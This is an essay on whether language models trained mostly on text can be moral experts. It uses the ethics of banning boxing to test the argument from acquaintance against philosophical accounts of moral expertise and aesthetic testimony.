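# Can AI systems trained on text be moral experts? The argument from acquaintance

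## The question and the argument from acquaintance

The argument from acquaintance is a philosophical objection to treating AI systems as authorities on right and wrong. It concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mostly from written text and which people now consult on moral as well as factual questions. For example, someone might ask a model whether the state should ban boxing. Its training text may include thousands of accounts of the sport, such as ringside reports, fighters' memoirs, medical papers on brain injury, and speeches for and against a ban, but the model has never seen or felt a bout. It gives a fluent answer that ends with a verdict. The question is whether that verdict counts as expert opinion, which would give the person who asked more reason to revise their own view than a stranger's opinion would.

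Anyone who says no because the model knows boxing only at second hand relies on an acquaintance requirement, the claim that a sound or authoritative evaluation of something needs first-hand familiarity with it. The claim is older than AI, and its best-known form comes from aesthetics, where the philosopher Richard Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects. People apply something like it in ordinary life when they tell a critic of the army to try serving first.

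Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* gives the popular version of the objection, that a chatbot has no lived experience to draw on. The column also cites an analysis of many studies in which people were more likely to follow advice the more expert they thought the adviser was, and it adds that perceived expertise may differ from actual expertise. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, describe the growing use of language models as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. It matters whether the objection is right, because if people wrongly take these systems for experts, they are giving a good deal of advice too much weight.

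### Acquaintance and description

In 1865, the Cambridge philosopher John Grote distinguished knowing a thing or a person from knowing such and such about them. Several languages have a separate verb for each, such as *kennen* and *wissen* in German, and *connaître* and *savoir* in French. Grote linked acquaintance to the presence of a thing to the senses, and knowledge about it to judgements and propositions. William James adopted Grote's terms in 1890 and added that words cannot convey acquaintance, a claim on which the argument about AI depends. Nobody can describe blue to a blind man so that he can guess what it is like. James thought the most one can do for friends who lack acquaintance with something is to tell them where to go and how to act there.

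The standard account is stricter. Bertrand Russell (1912), in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his book *The Problems of Philosophy*, defined acquaintance as direct awareness of something, without inference or any knowledge of truths about it. He is acquainted with his table's colour when he looks at it and with its hardness when he touches it, but not with the table itself. He knows the table only by description, as "the physical object which causes" those sensations. In knowledge by description, we know that exactly one thing fits a certain description, though we are never directly aware of the thing itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* gives a looser modern version, which contrasts direct, non-inferential access with indirect, inferential knowledge, and notes that philosophers dispute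 whether there is any privileged knowledge of the direct kind.

On Russell's definition, nobody has acquaintance with boxing. A boxer has acquaintance with the ache in his own ribs, his fear and the look of a glove coming at him, but not with his opponent's body, which is a physical object, or his opponent's pain, which belongs to another mind. A requirement this strict would disqualify every human judge as well as every machine, so it could not distinguish between them. The debate about AI therefore needs a wider sense of acquaintance, namely first-hand familiarity with a thing, gained by perceiving it, undergoing it or taking part in it. Russell allowed something similar when he wrote that voters may be acquainted with a candidate "in the only sense in which one can be acquainted with someone else".

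In the same chapter, Russell also says that we can be more or less removed from acquaintance with someone. His ranking runs from people who knew Bismarck, to people who know of him only through history, to people who think about the man in the iron mask without any idea who he was. The last case is the longest-lived of men, of whom we know only what the phrase implies. Boxing allows a similar ranking, from the fighter to the cornerman, the ringside regular and the person who has read one newspaper report.

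Russell's "fundamental principle" is that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with every constituent of it. Descriptions must therefore eventually rest on things we are acquainted with. A reader who has never been near a boxing ring can still follow a fighter's memoir because she has at some time been hit, out of breath and afraid, and she can piece together the bout from those experiences. If a language model has no acquaintance with anything, then by Russell's principle it cannot understand even the memoir's first sentence, let alone have an expert view of the sport. So the worry about models can take a modest form, that they lack acquaintance with boxing, as most people do. It can also take a sweeping form, that they lack acquaintance with everything, which is true of no person. The sweeping form is stronger only for someone who accepts the principle, and Russell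 himself conceded that he had not answered all the objections to it.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers that is first trained to predict text. Software splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it given the tokens before it. Given "the referee stopped the fight because of a cut over his left", a good model puts most of its probability on "eye". To predict this well across millions of documents, it has to capture many regularities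 in how people write about fights, including regularities in what they praise and condemn.

A second stage of training teaches the predictor to answer questions. Human raters compare pairs of answers, or another model compares them against a written list of principles, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer that was preferred. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of the advice that language models give, holds that models carry the priorities and biases of both their training data and these later procedures. A model's verdict on boxing thus has two sources, what writers wrote and what raters preferred. The raters may never have watched a bout either, and the second stage gives the model no experience of one.

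"Trained on text" is a simplification. Current models also take in images and sound, and they use software to search the web, run programs and operate other applications. A model that processes video of a bout has more than a written description of it, and it is fair to ask whether this amounts to perceiving the bout, since most boxing fans have only watched on a screen themselves. Still, nearly everything a model has on human practices comes from records that other people made, most of them verbal, and the model has not undergone what those records describe. For example, no model has made weight for a fight or had a headache after one. Programming is an exception. Models write code, run it, see it fail and fix it, often alongside human programmers, so it would be odd to insist that they know programming only from descriptions. The argument is strongest for practices that involve a body,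 or a place among other people over years, and boxing involves both.

### The argument and two ways to resist it

With "text-trained model" as shorthand for a system of this sort, the argument runs:

1. A judge's moral judgement of a practice is expert only if the judge has acquaintance with that practice.
2. A text-trained model has only knowledge by description of nearly all human practices, boxing among them.
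3. So a text-trained model's moral judgements of those practices are not expert.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only the model's standing as an expert. The model may still be right that the state should ban boxing, even if only by chance. The conclusion also does not rank the model below an ordinary person, since most people who argue about boxing have never boxed, and by premise 1 their judgements are not expert either. If the argument succeeds, the model's judgement has no claim to extra weight, but anyone can still check the reasons the model gives.

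*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these systems as human, offers one possible reason to believe premise 1. It notes that accounts of human moral judgement usually treat inference as one capacity among several, including feeling, embodied experience and participation in practices that have norms. These accounts describe how people judge, but they don't show that a judge who lacked one of these capacities would judge badly. Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, comes closer to supporting the premise. He argues that a lack of acquaintance with other people's suffering can explain why someone cares too little about it, and that an empathic person's distress approximates such acquaintance. If he is right, a person can know every fact about an injury and still lack some knowledge that bears on how they respond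 to it. This falls well short of establishing premise 1, because Atiq's subject is insufficient concern, and a judge could conceivably give suffering its proper weight in a verdict without feeling anything about it.

Sparrow (2021) gives the best-developed argument of this kind in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. The doctors could try to save the father, who would probably live another ten years in poorer health, or let him die and use his organs to save three strangers. Adam enters the facts into an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces what a panel of experts would advise. He follows its recommendation and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam is a fool, but does not think the same of a man who lets an app calculate his mortgage interest or a good garage diagnose his car. He argues that moral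 advice is different because its weight depends partly on the life of the person giving it, and that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced the same dilemma or a similar one. The same sentence about a dying parent can therefore carry weight when one person says it and none when another does. On Sparrow's view, machines have not lived lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and they lack the faces and bodies through which we tell wisdom from glibness.

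Sparrow's case is related to the argument from acquaintance but distinct from it. He denies that "ethical expertise" exists, in people or in machines, so he could not accept premise 1 as a rule for telling experts from non-experts. Philosophers disagree about that denial. Experience might teach an adviser something about the matter, or it might show her listeners that she means what she says. Sparrow's appeal to life history does not separate these two roles, and only the first bears on premise 1. His test of having faced a similar dilemma also gives an unexpected result for boxing, because the person who has faced the dilemma of whether to ban a sport is a former minister or a member of a medical council, who may never have boxed.

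One way to resist the argument is to deny that a judge needs acquaintance at all. Whether boxing should be legal depends largely on how often it damages brains, how freely poor teenagers choose it and what happened where governments banned it. Statements can convey all of that. Sparrow partly agrees. He grants that much of the advice people want on moral questions is really about the facts, and that advice drawn from ethical theory is worth the same whoever delivers it. He therefore accepts that machines can give the kind of advice a book can give, which may be most of what a decision on boxing requires. A defender of premise 1 has to identify something else that the decision depends on and that a careful reader of the medical and social evidence would miss. The obvious candidate is what the sport is worth to the people who devote their lives to it.

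Someone who grants that much can still resist in another place. Perhaps a good judge must grasp what fighters get out of fighting, and perhaps fighting is not the only way to grasp it. By definition a description does not supply acquaintance. It may all the same supply what acquaintance was supposed to contribute to the judgement. Russell thought the chief importance of knowledge by description was that it lets us "pass beyond the limits of our private experience". Grote went further in one respect: he held it a mistake, once we know everything there is to know about a thing, to feel that something is still wanting because we have not met the thing itself. (His target was the philosophers' idea of an unknowable "thing in itself", and he did not have moral judgement in mind.)

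A speed-dating study reported in Scientific American gives this second reply a little support. Students received either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of how the activity had gone. They expected the profile to be the better guide, but those who read the account predicted their own experience more accurately. The account conveyed first-hand experience in words that helped its readers. But those readers already knew what it is like to meet a stranger and like or dislike them, and they were predicting their own reactions to a date, which is very different from making an ethical judgment. A text-trained model has far more such accounts than any student, but Russell's principle casts doubt on whether it has the acquaintance needed to understand them.

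The replies need different kinds of support. Whether a moral judge needs acquaintance is a question for moral philosophy. If acquaintance is unnecessary, it is unnecessary for everyone, and how a model learned has no bearing on its standing as a judge. How much descriptions can convey is partly an empirical question, and the answer could differ for different parts of one practice. Text might convey the rules of boxing and its place in a neighbourhood almost completely, but hardly convey the fear before a bout at all.

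### Good behaviour and consciousness

Whether models behave well is a separate question from whether they are moral experts. A model may refuse to help fix a fight, never insult anyone and still have no more claim than the next person to an expert moral view on boxing. The same distinction applies to humans, and Sparrow remarks that there is little evidence that people who teach ethics are more moral than anyone else. The distinction also affects how to read test results. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. If those humans are ordinary people, a perfect match would show that the model judges as they do, but an expert's judgement by definition deserves more weight than an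 ordinary person's.

Consciousness is harder to set aside, because one kind of acquaintance, undergoing something, seems to require a conscious subject. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a pair of studies on whether models can shift people's moral inclinations, observes that people often see machines as lacking "experience", the capacity to feel, and that many regard this capacity as fundamental to human morality. This is evidence about how people see machines, and it leaves open whether machines feel and whether a moral judge has to. The argument from acquaintance does not depend on whether models are conscious. A conscious model would still never have boxed, and its knowledge of the sport would be as second-hand as that of a conscious woman who has spent her life in a convent. If no model is conscious, then none can undergo anything, but someone would still have to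 show that perceiving a bout through a camera, or taking part in a practice through software, also requires feeling.

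## What moral expertise is

Premise 1 of the argument from acquaintance is that judging a practice expertly requires first-hand familiarity with it. Whether that is right depends on what gives an expert's moral judgements their extra weight, and philosophers disagree about that. Most of them do believe in moral expertise. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce's *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* cites a survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries, the vast majority of whom held that belief. Nearly half thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills on moral matters and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions, though this may reflect philosophers' opinion of their own profession as much as the nature of expertise.

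### Being right and arguing well

On the simplest account, a moral expert is someone who is right more often than other people. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) makes this more precise by defining a "Strong Moral Expert" as someone who knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position, and who reliably infers from it and the relevant facts the conclusions that matter in practice. This definition doesn't require acquaintance, because it doesn't specify how the expert came by her true beliefs. Experience may well be what makes people reliable, but anyone who became reliable another way would be just as much an expert. On this account, premise 1 is an empirical hypothesis that is hard to test, because the tester would need to know which moral verdicts are correct.

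Peter Singer made the best-known case that moral philosophers are moral experts in "Moral Experts", a short article published in 1972 (Singer 2024) and reprinted in his *Writings on an Ethical Life*. To decide whether to eat meat, for example, Singer has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for possible bias from his own liking for meat. Because none of this is easy, he argues, someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to think should reach "a soundly based conclusion more often" than someone with neither advantage. Moral philosophers have both. In 1984, Singer and Deane Wells listed the requirements as an understanding of ethics and its main theories, skill in moral argument, and appropriate information about the matter in hand. A philosopher asked about boxing may know nothing about it at first, but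 she can read up on it like anyone else.

Singer's account thus requires information but doesn't specify its source. Schaefer and Savulescu's 2019 account, as described by Bina and colleagues, comes a little closer to an acquaintance condition. It lists six capacities of a reliable moral judge: logical competence, a grasp of moral concepts, competence with empirical facts, openness to revising one's opinions, avoidance of bias, and "empathic understanding" (understanding other people's situations and points of view). Someone judging the morality of boxing would have to understand how a fight looks to a fighter. The list doesn't settle whether she could learn that from memoirs or would have to fight herself, which is the question at issue in the argument from acquaintance.

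Mintz-Woo doubts that philosophers are strong experts and claims only that they are "Weak Moral Experts", who know the moral theories that philosophers consider possibly correct and can work out what follows from each. If someone defends boxing on the principle that adults may consent to any injury, a weak expert can point out that the same principle would allow duels with swords. The defender must then decide whether to accept duels or give up the principle. The expert gives people reason to revise their views by showing them such implications, but her own verdict on boxing carries no extra weight. Mintz-Woo also rejects Singer's emphasis on time to think, since a strong chess player needs less time than a novice. On this view, a language model's ability to answer in seconds would not count against its expertise.

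Michael Cholbi has objected that accounts of this kind would count someone as an expert even if she were indifferent to her own moral advice, and that we would not trust such a person. If he is right, a model might fail to be an expert for a reason unrelated to acquaintance, because it is far from clear that a model is motivated by anything. Bina and colleagues reply that judging well and acting well are separate achievements. Their reply seems right for an adviser on public policy, because the quality of her arguments about boxing, for example, does not depend on how she behaves in her own life.

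### Understanding and skill

Other philosophers think moral expertise depends mainly on understanding, rather than on a record of correct answers. Bina and colleagues, drawing on Alison Hills, hold that understanding why an act is wrong is partly a matter of having the right information and partly of being able to use it, by connecting the facts, following an explanation, and applying the same considerations to a new case. Someone who believes that boxing is wrong only because a philosopher told her so cannot work out whether headguards or shorter bouts would change that conclusion. On this account, experts help others mainly by giving reasons, and many philosophers think something is wrong with adopting a moral view on an expert's word alone.

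Hills's account does not mention acquaintance either, though it could enter indirectly. If nobody can grasp why humiliation counts against an act without having felt humiliated, then moral understanding requires some first-hand experience, but that premise would need its own argument. It is also not obvious that someone who has moral understanding must be able to explain their verdicts. Paulina Sliwa describes Julie, who is kind and honest and does the right thing because she responds to the morally relevant features of each situation, but who can say little more than "it would be unkind not to help". Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. A language model, by contrast, can explain its verdicts at any length, but it is not clear whether it responds to the features it lists.

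The clearest acquaintance condition comes from philosophers who treat ethics as a practical skill. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the idea that intelligence consists in following rules, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe five stages of this skill in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991). A novice follows simple rules, such as "never lie". An advanced beginner learns from cases when the rule needs qualifying, such as when the truth would seriously hurt someone. A competent performer faces more considerations than rules can handle and deliberately chooses a plan. A proficient performer sees at once what matters in a situation but still has to think about what to do, and an expert mostly responds without deliberating. The Dreyfuses conclude that an ethics of principles belongs to the beginner's stage. On their view, experts return to principles only when a situation is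 unfamiliar, and they often cannot explain what they do. Rousse and Dreyfus, in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill*, say explicitly that the last steps take experience, through which typical situations become familiar and make sense spontaneously.

This supports premise 1 only in part. The Dreyfuses require experience of moral life in general, such as promises, quarrels and other people's trouble, and someone can have a great deal of it without having been near a boxing gym. Her expertise would not automatically extend to the gym, though, because it would be unfamiliar and she would have to deliberate as a beginner does. A language model resembles the expert more than the novice in that it has learned from an enormous number of examples and usually answers without looking up a rule, but it did not have to live with the consequences in any of them.

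The skill account has a weakness that matters for choosing human experts too. An intuitive expert may be expert only in the moral code of her own society, and if the code is bad she will apply it smoothly and be unable to defend it. Singer observed in 1972 that a good person could live unreflectively only if the code were perfect and undisputed. Julia Annas therefore requires a moral expert to have practical skill and also to be able to explain and teach her reasons. Bina and colleagues think this is too demanding. They propose a pluralist view, on which moral experts do different jobs. Some help others think through hard cases, such as a hospital's decision about a dying patient, and they need arguments and information more than a virtuous private life. Others show by example how to be a good friend or colleague, and they need no theory. On this view, whether expertise requires acquaintance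 depends on the job. Deciding whether to ban boxing, for example, is a very different job from training a frightened teenager for his first bout.

### Whether there are any experts

Sparrow's denial that ethical expertise exists has a long history behind it. One source is the idea that every ordinary person has access to moral truth, so nobody can belong to a moral elite. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) traces this idea to the Protestant Reformation and its rejection of human gatekeepers to salvation. He finds the idea appealing but doubts that it is true. If morality is objective, he argues, it would be a giant coincidence if even the least able normal adult could grasp all its truths. This would be guaranteed only if something had shaped morality to fit human abilities, which on a secular view seems to make morality a human construction.

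His main reply, which does not depend on that argument, is that even if everyone is equally able, in principle, to work out what morality requires, people may not have developed that ability equally. In the same way, people with an equal capacity to learn French do not all become fluent. Some people have learned more about morality, and others could defer to them. Sreenivasan supports this with the example of children, who everybody agrees should defer to their elders on moral matters. If the elders know more when the child is seventeen, they very probably still know more when he is nineteen. Anyone who denies this has to hold either that moral learning stops early in adult life or that coming of age closes the remaining gap.

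This shows convincingly that some people know more about morality than others, which is all the reliability account needs. Sreenivasan names experience as one source of the difference, remarking that the wise people of legend are always old. But he doesn't analyse the causes further, so his argument supports moral expertise but not premise 1. It also doesn't directly support the claim that a language model could be a moral expert. We can infer that a grandmother has learned from her years because we know roughly how people learn from living, but the amount of text in a model's training set gives us no comparable grounds for inferring that the model has learned about morality.

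### How steady philosophers' verdicts are

If moral philosophers are experts, irrelevant details should not change their verdicts much. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this by presenting hypothetical cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair of cases involved a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch by the same standard, whereas people who see Switch first often approve of it and then treat Push as worse. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

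Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The table gives the share of people who rated their two cases as morally equivalent.

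| Who judged | Other case | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | Push | 24% | 45% |
| All participants | Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Push or Drop | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | Push or Drop | 42% | 52% |

At least roughly a fifth of the participants would have answered differently if they had seen the two cases in the other order. Order doesn't affect whether the cases differ morally, so one of the two answers must be wrong. The order effect was not detectably different between philosophers as a group and the other participants. Ethicists shifted more, but this could be chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Half of all participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.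 They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller.

Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme certain to save some of the people at risk from a disaster and a gamble on saving all or none of them. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options stated how many would die, but 32% did when equivalent options stated how many would be saved. Among the non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

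A more striking claim from the first study did not replicate. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that the order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected which principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Schwitzgebel took this to show that philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts they had reached for other reasons. In the larger study, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no sign of the effect.

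The result for verdicts is firmer, and it counts against treating a philosopher's snap judgement of a case as expert evidence. It counts less against weak expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite work in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on Daily Nous, reports its writers' own experiment on five well-known biases. Expert ethicists showed some of the biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. None of this tests the acquaintance requirement. Hardly anyone has faced a real trolley problem, and the Dreyfuses would expect experts to lose their advantage in such an unfamiliar situation. A nurse's verdicts about nursing may still be steadier than an ethicist's verdicts about trolley problems.

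### Disagreement and the credentials problem

Philosophers also disagree about particular cases, principles and what morality is. This disagreement complicates any attempt to copy expertise, as a system called MedEthEx shows. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes how one professional medical ethicist trained the system on dilemmas that doctors face, such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly it bore on each of four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right overall. The program searched for a rule that would produce all her verdicts from her scores, and applied that rule to new cases.

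MedEthEx had no contact with patients, but if years on the wards had improved the judgement of the ethicist who trained it, the system would share some of the benefit, at least in cases like those she had judged. A system may therefore benefit from acquaintance that it does not have itself. But if a second ethicist gives the same scores and the opposite verdict, no rule can match both, and MedEthEx has no means of deciding between them. It can only approximate the ethicist who trained it. A language model can learn from writing on both sides and describe the dispute fairly, but when it gives a verdict, the preferences its developer trained into it help determine which side it takes.

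Schuster and Kilov argue that pooling many ordinary judgements, which developers might do to avoid choosing an expert, does not work for controversial moral questions. The Condorcet jury theorem supports pooling when voters judge independently and each has a probability *p* above 0.5 of being right. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if *p* = 0.6, but only about 2% of the time if *p* = 0.4. The method works for labelling photographs, where clear pictures of the same face can settle who is in a blurred one. On controversial moral questions, they argue, nobody can show that *p* is above 0.5, and a prejudice that most voters share would also break the condition of independence.

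Agreement among hospital ethicists partly answers the objection from disagreement. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* points out that they agree on many principles, such as that patients who are capable of deciding may refuse all treatment, and that a relative who decides for a patient should decide as the patient would want. Many of their hard cases depend on facts, such as whether a patient is in pain or an old directive still reflects her wishes. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that nobody can be a moral expert without knowledge of moral theory, but these ethicists seem to agree without having settled on a theory. Their agreement makes the profession's advice more predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the advice is correct, because people who share training and a legal system might agree on a mistake.

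The credentials problem, which Cholbi named in 2007, is that someone who doesn't know what is right cannot tell whether an expert's advice is correct, while someone who does know doesn't need the expert. This problem would remain even if moral experts existed. Sarah McGrath makes the related point that ethics lacks the independent checks that other fields have. A biopsy can show which of two dermatologists was right about a mole, but no comparable test can settle a disagreement between two ethicists about boxing.

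Sreenivasan does not try to explain in his central argument how to identify a reliable moral adviser. In his example, a man wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for his poor cousin's hotel, and asks his friend Gina. Sreenivasan stipulates that the man knows Gina to be a reliable judge of generosity. A real person might learn that a friend is reliable by following her advice over the years and later coming to see why it was good. Schaefer and Savulescu's list offers a different kind of check, since an outsider can often spot a contradiction, a factual error or an obvious bias without knowing the right answer. These checks can expose a bad adviser, but they cannot decide between two careful ones who start from different values. The same checks and the same limit apply to language models. Comparing a model's verdicts with an answer key does not remove the limit, because somebody had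 to decide which answers were right.

### Which accounts leave room for a model

A system without acquaintance could most easily be a weak expert, because it can learn moral theories and their implications from books, as philosophers do. It could also satisfy Singer's conditions if written information about a practice is enough. The reliability account allows it to be an expert too, but the credentials problem makes it hard to tell whether any system could become reliable without acquaintance. Hills's account excludes it only if there are moral reasons that nobody can grasp without first-hand experience, and the same is true of the empathic understanding on Schaefer and Savulescu's list. The Dreyfuses' account excludes it because they require experience of situations, and so does Annas's, which requires practical skill as well as explanation. On the pluralist view, such a system might be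 an expert adviser on whether to ban boxing, but it could not be an example for a young fighter to follow in the gym.

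## The demand for first-hand acquaintance, in aesthetics and in ethics

Philosophers of art have defended an acquaintance requirement at length, but moral philosophers rarely have. The standard text in aesthetics is a single sentence in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, where Richard Wollheim writes that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and do not pass from one person to another "except within very narrow limits". On this view, someone who has never seen Picasso's *Guernica* is in no position to judge that it is harrowing, even if a friend who has seen it tells her so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), Wollheim took himself to be stating a consensus and treated the principle as close to a truism that needed no defence.

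The idea goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). If a man does not find a poem beautiful, Kant wrote, a hundred voices praising it "will not force his innermost agreement". Kant gave more attention to a related claim, that no rule can prove a thing beautiful. A "principle of taste" would allow a proof by syllogism: everything with a certain feature is beautiful, this building has the feature, so this building is beautiful. Kant denied that any such principles exist, so for him neither other people's reports nor inference from a rule can replace looking for oneself. Earlier in the century, Francis Hutcheson had suggested that beautiful things combine uniformity and variety in the right ratio, but a person with no taste might be unable to tell which ratio was right.

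Wollheim wrote that judgements of aesthetic value are subject to his principle "unlike judgements of moral knowledge", so anyone who wants to use it against moral advice from AI has to remove that exception. Whether removing it is justified depends on what the principle demands and why ethics was supposed to be exempt.

### What kind of demand it is

Wollheim's claim about experience does not by itself explain his claim about transmission. Lopes, in *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, gives the example of an owner who believes from first-hand experience that her cat is brown. She can tell a friend, and the friend then knows it too. Aesthetic judgement must therefore depend on experience in some special way, but philosophers disagree about how.

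Some take the principle to mean that a person cannot know that a thing is beautiful without being acquainted with it. One argument for this is that each beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way, and nobody can understand the claim that it is beautiful without grasping that way. Malcolm Budd replied that understanding "this is green" may require some experience of green, but not of this particular shade.

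Robert Hopkins thinks the principle may instead express a norm about which beliefs we should form. On his view, a trusted critic can put us in a position to know that a film is great, but it is still wrong to adopt the belief on her word, for some reason other than a lack of evidence. C. Thi Nguyen suggests one such reason. He thinks we engage with art mainly for the sake of engaging with it, so adopting someone else's verdict is like running a marathon and catching a taxi to the finish. This explanation doesn't work well for ethics. A legislator deciding whether to ban boxing needs the right answer because young men's brains are at risk, whether or not she enjoys working it out.

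Lopes reads the principle as a claim about what an aesthetic judgement is. A picture can show a line's grace only by showing its shape, but words can convey either without the other. "The line is graceful" leaves out the shape, while "the line fits the equation *y*(*x*² + *a*²) = *a*³" gives the exact shape that makes it graceful but leaves out the grace. Lopes holds that an aesthetic judgement presents grace and shape together, as a picture does, so pictures can transmit it but words cannot. Words can transmit an aesthetic belief, which may be well founded and useful. In a story Lopes takes from Alan Tormey, a man tells a friend that one Italian fresco is superior to Perugino's. The friend says he had not realised the man had been to Italy, and the man admits that he has not and that he got the opinion from someone else. Tormey thinks the admission shows that the man was not entitled to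 make the claim. Lopes agrees if the man was posing as a critic, whose job is to guide other people's looking, but thinks the borrowed opinion is perfectly good for someone deciding which towns to visit.

Wollheim probably did not mean this. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, points out that his sentence uses "judgement" and "knowledge" interchangeably, which suggests a claim about what people can know. Lopes's reading also makes the principle much less useful to a critic of AI. If "moral judgement" named a state that people enter only by perceiving an act, a text-trained model could not make moral judgements about boxing, but its moral *beliefs* about boxing might still be truer than most people's. Hopkins's reading has a similar consequence, because a speaker can be right even if others should not take the speaker's word. The argument from acquaintance works only if the principle means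 that people who lack acquaintance know less.

Even on that reading, most of the debate in aesthetics concerns a listener who lacks acquaintance and a speaker who has it. Fileva defends deference with a scene from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*, in which a famous violin teacher, Hans Fechter, hears a girl play and dismisses her talent. Fileva thinks the girl's own teacher, who had believed her gifted, may reasonably change her mind on Fechter's word because he is better qualified to judge. But Fechter heard the girl play, so a philosopher can accept everything Fileva says about deference and still doubt an adviser who has heard nothing.

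### Photographs and reproductions

The acquaintance principle would be false if it demanded an encounter with the object itself. Many people who find *Guernica* harrowing have seen it only in books, and few philosophers would say they are in no position to judge it. Tormey himself allowed that a reproduction can be an adequate surrogate for the original. Lopes cites a review of eight studies in which people who rated scenery from photographs gave similar ratings to people who saw it in person.

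In 2018 Errol Lord proposed a repair, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He suggested that what matters is acquaintance with a highly specific aesthetic property, such as the particular way in which *Guernica* is harrowing. A good photograph can supply that acquaintance, but a friend's remark that the painting is harrowing cannot. Lord thinks relying on other people falls short of an ideal but can be valuable, especially for novices. He does not bar people without this acquaintance from judging.

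*In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli 2023) also distinguishes acquaintance with an object from acquaintance with a property. A blindfolded visitor who taps a painting has in some sense encountered the object, but not its visual qualities. Conversely, someone who has studied how Titian balances the figures in *Diana and Actaeon* has a reasonably good sense of the balance in *Diana and Callisto*, even if she has never seen it. On this account, acquaintance comes in degrees, and experience of one thing can partly substitute for experience of another.

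In ethics, requiring acquaintance with a property rather than an object would change who counts as acquainted. A retired referee is acquainted with the object, boxing, about as well as anyone can be. But if the property that matters is what brain damage does to a family, a woman who nursed her father through dementia may be better acquainted with it than the referee, even if she has never watched a fight.

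Philosophers disagree more about whether a description can be a surrogate. Louise Hanson argues that it cannot, because a description does not look or sound like the thing described. Sauchelli replies that an English translation of *Death in Venice* sounds nothing like the German original but keeps many of its aesthetic qualities, so words can stand in for a work made of words. But he thinks words are usually too coarse to capture how a particular landscape is beautiful. Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, takes seriously the more radical possibility that a description is sometimes enough for an adequate aesthetic judgement.

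Fileva's discussion of photographs supports the same view. Fileva says that when someone concludes from a photograph that Audrey Hepburn was beautiful, the photograph works much like a purely descriptive report, in that it supplies descriptive information and the viewer does the evaluating. If photographs are acceptable only for that reason, the demand for acquaintance is replaced by a demand that people grasp the grounds of their own verdicts, which Hopkins calls the Requirement. The comparison does not account for the difference Lopes found between a drawn curve and its equation. But a mathematician might picture the curve from the equation and find it graceful, so the difference between pictures and words depends partly on what the reader can imagine.

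### Why ethics was exempt

It sounds wrong to say "*Guernica* is harrowing, though I've never seen it", but fine to say "The bombing of Guernica was an atrocity, though I wasn't there". People constantly judge acts they did not witness. Jurors, historians and appeal judges all work from accounts. People also judge acts that never happened. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested worked from short descriptions of runaway boxcars, and nobody thought they needed to see a real one.

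We may accept descriptions in ethics partly because we have no alternative. Even in aesthetics, people seem more willing to accept testimony about lost works and performances, which nobody can go and see. Most acts are likewise over before anyone else judges them. That would explain why we accept descriptions of them, but it would not show that descriptions are as good as being there.

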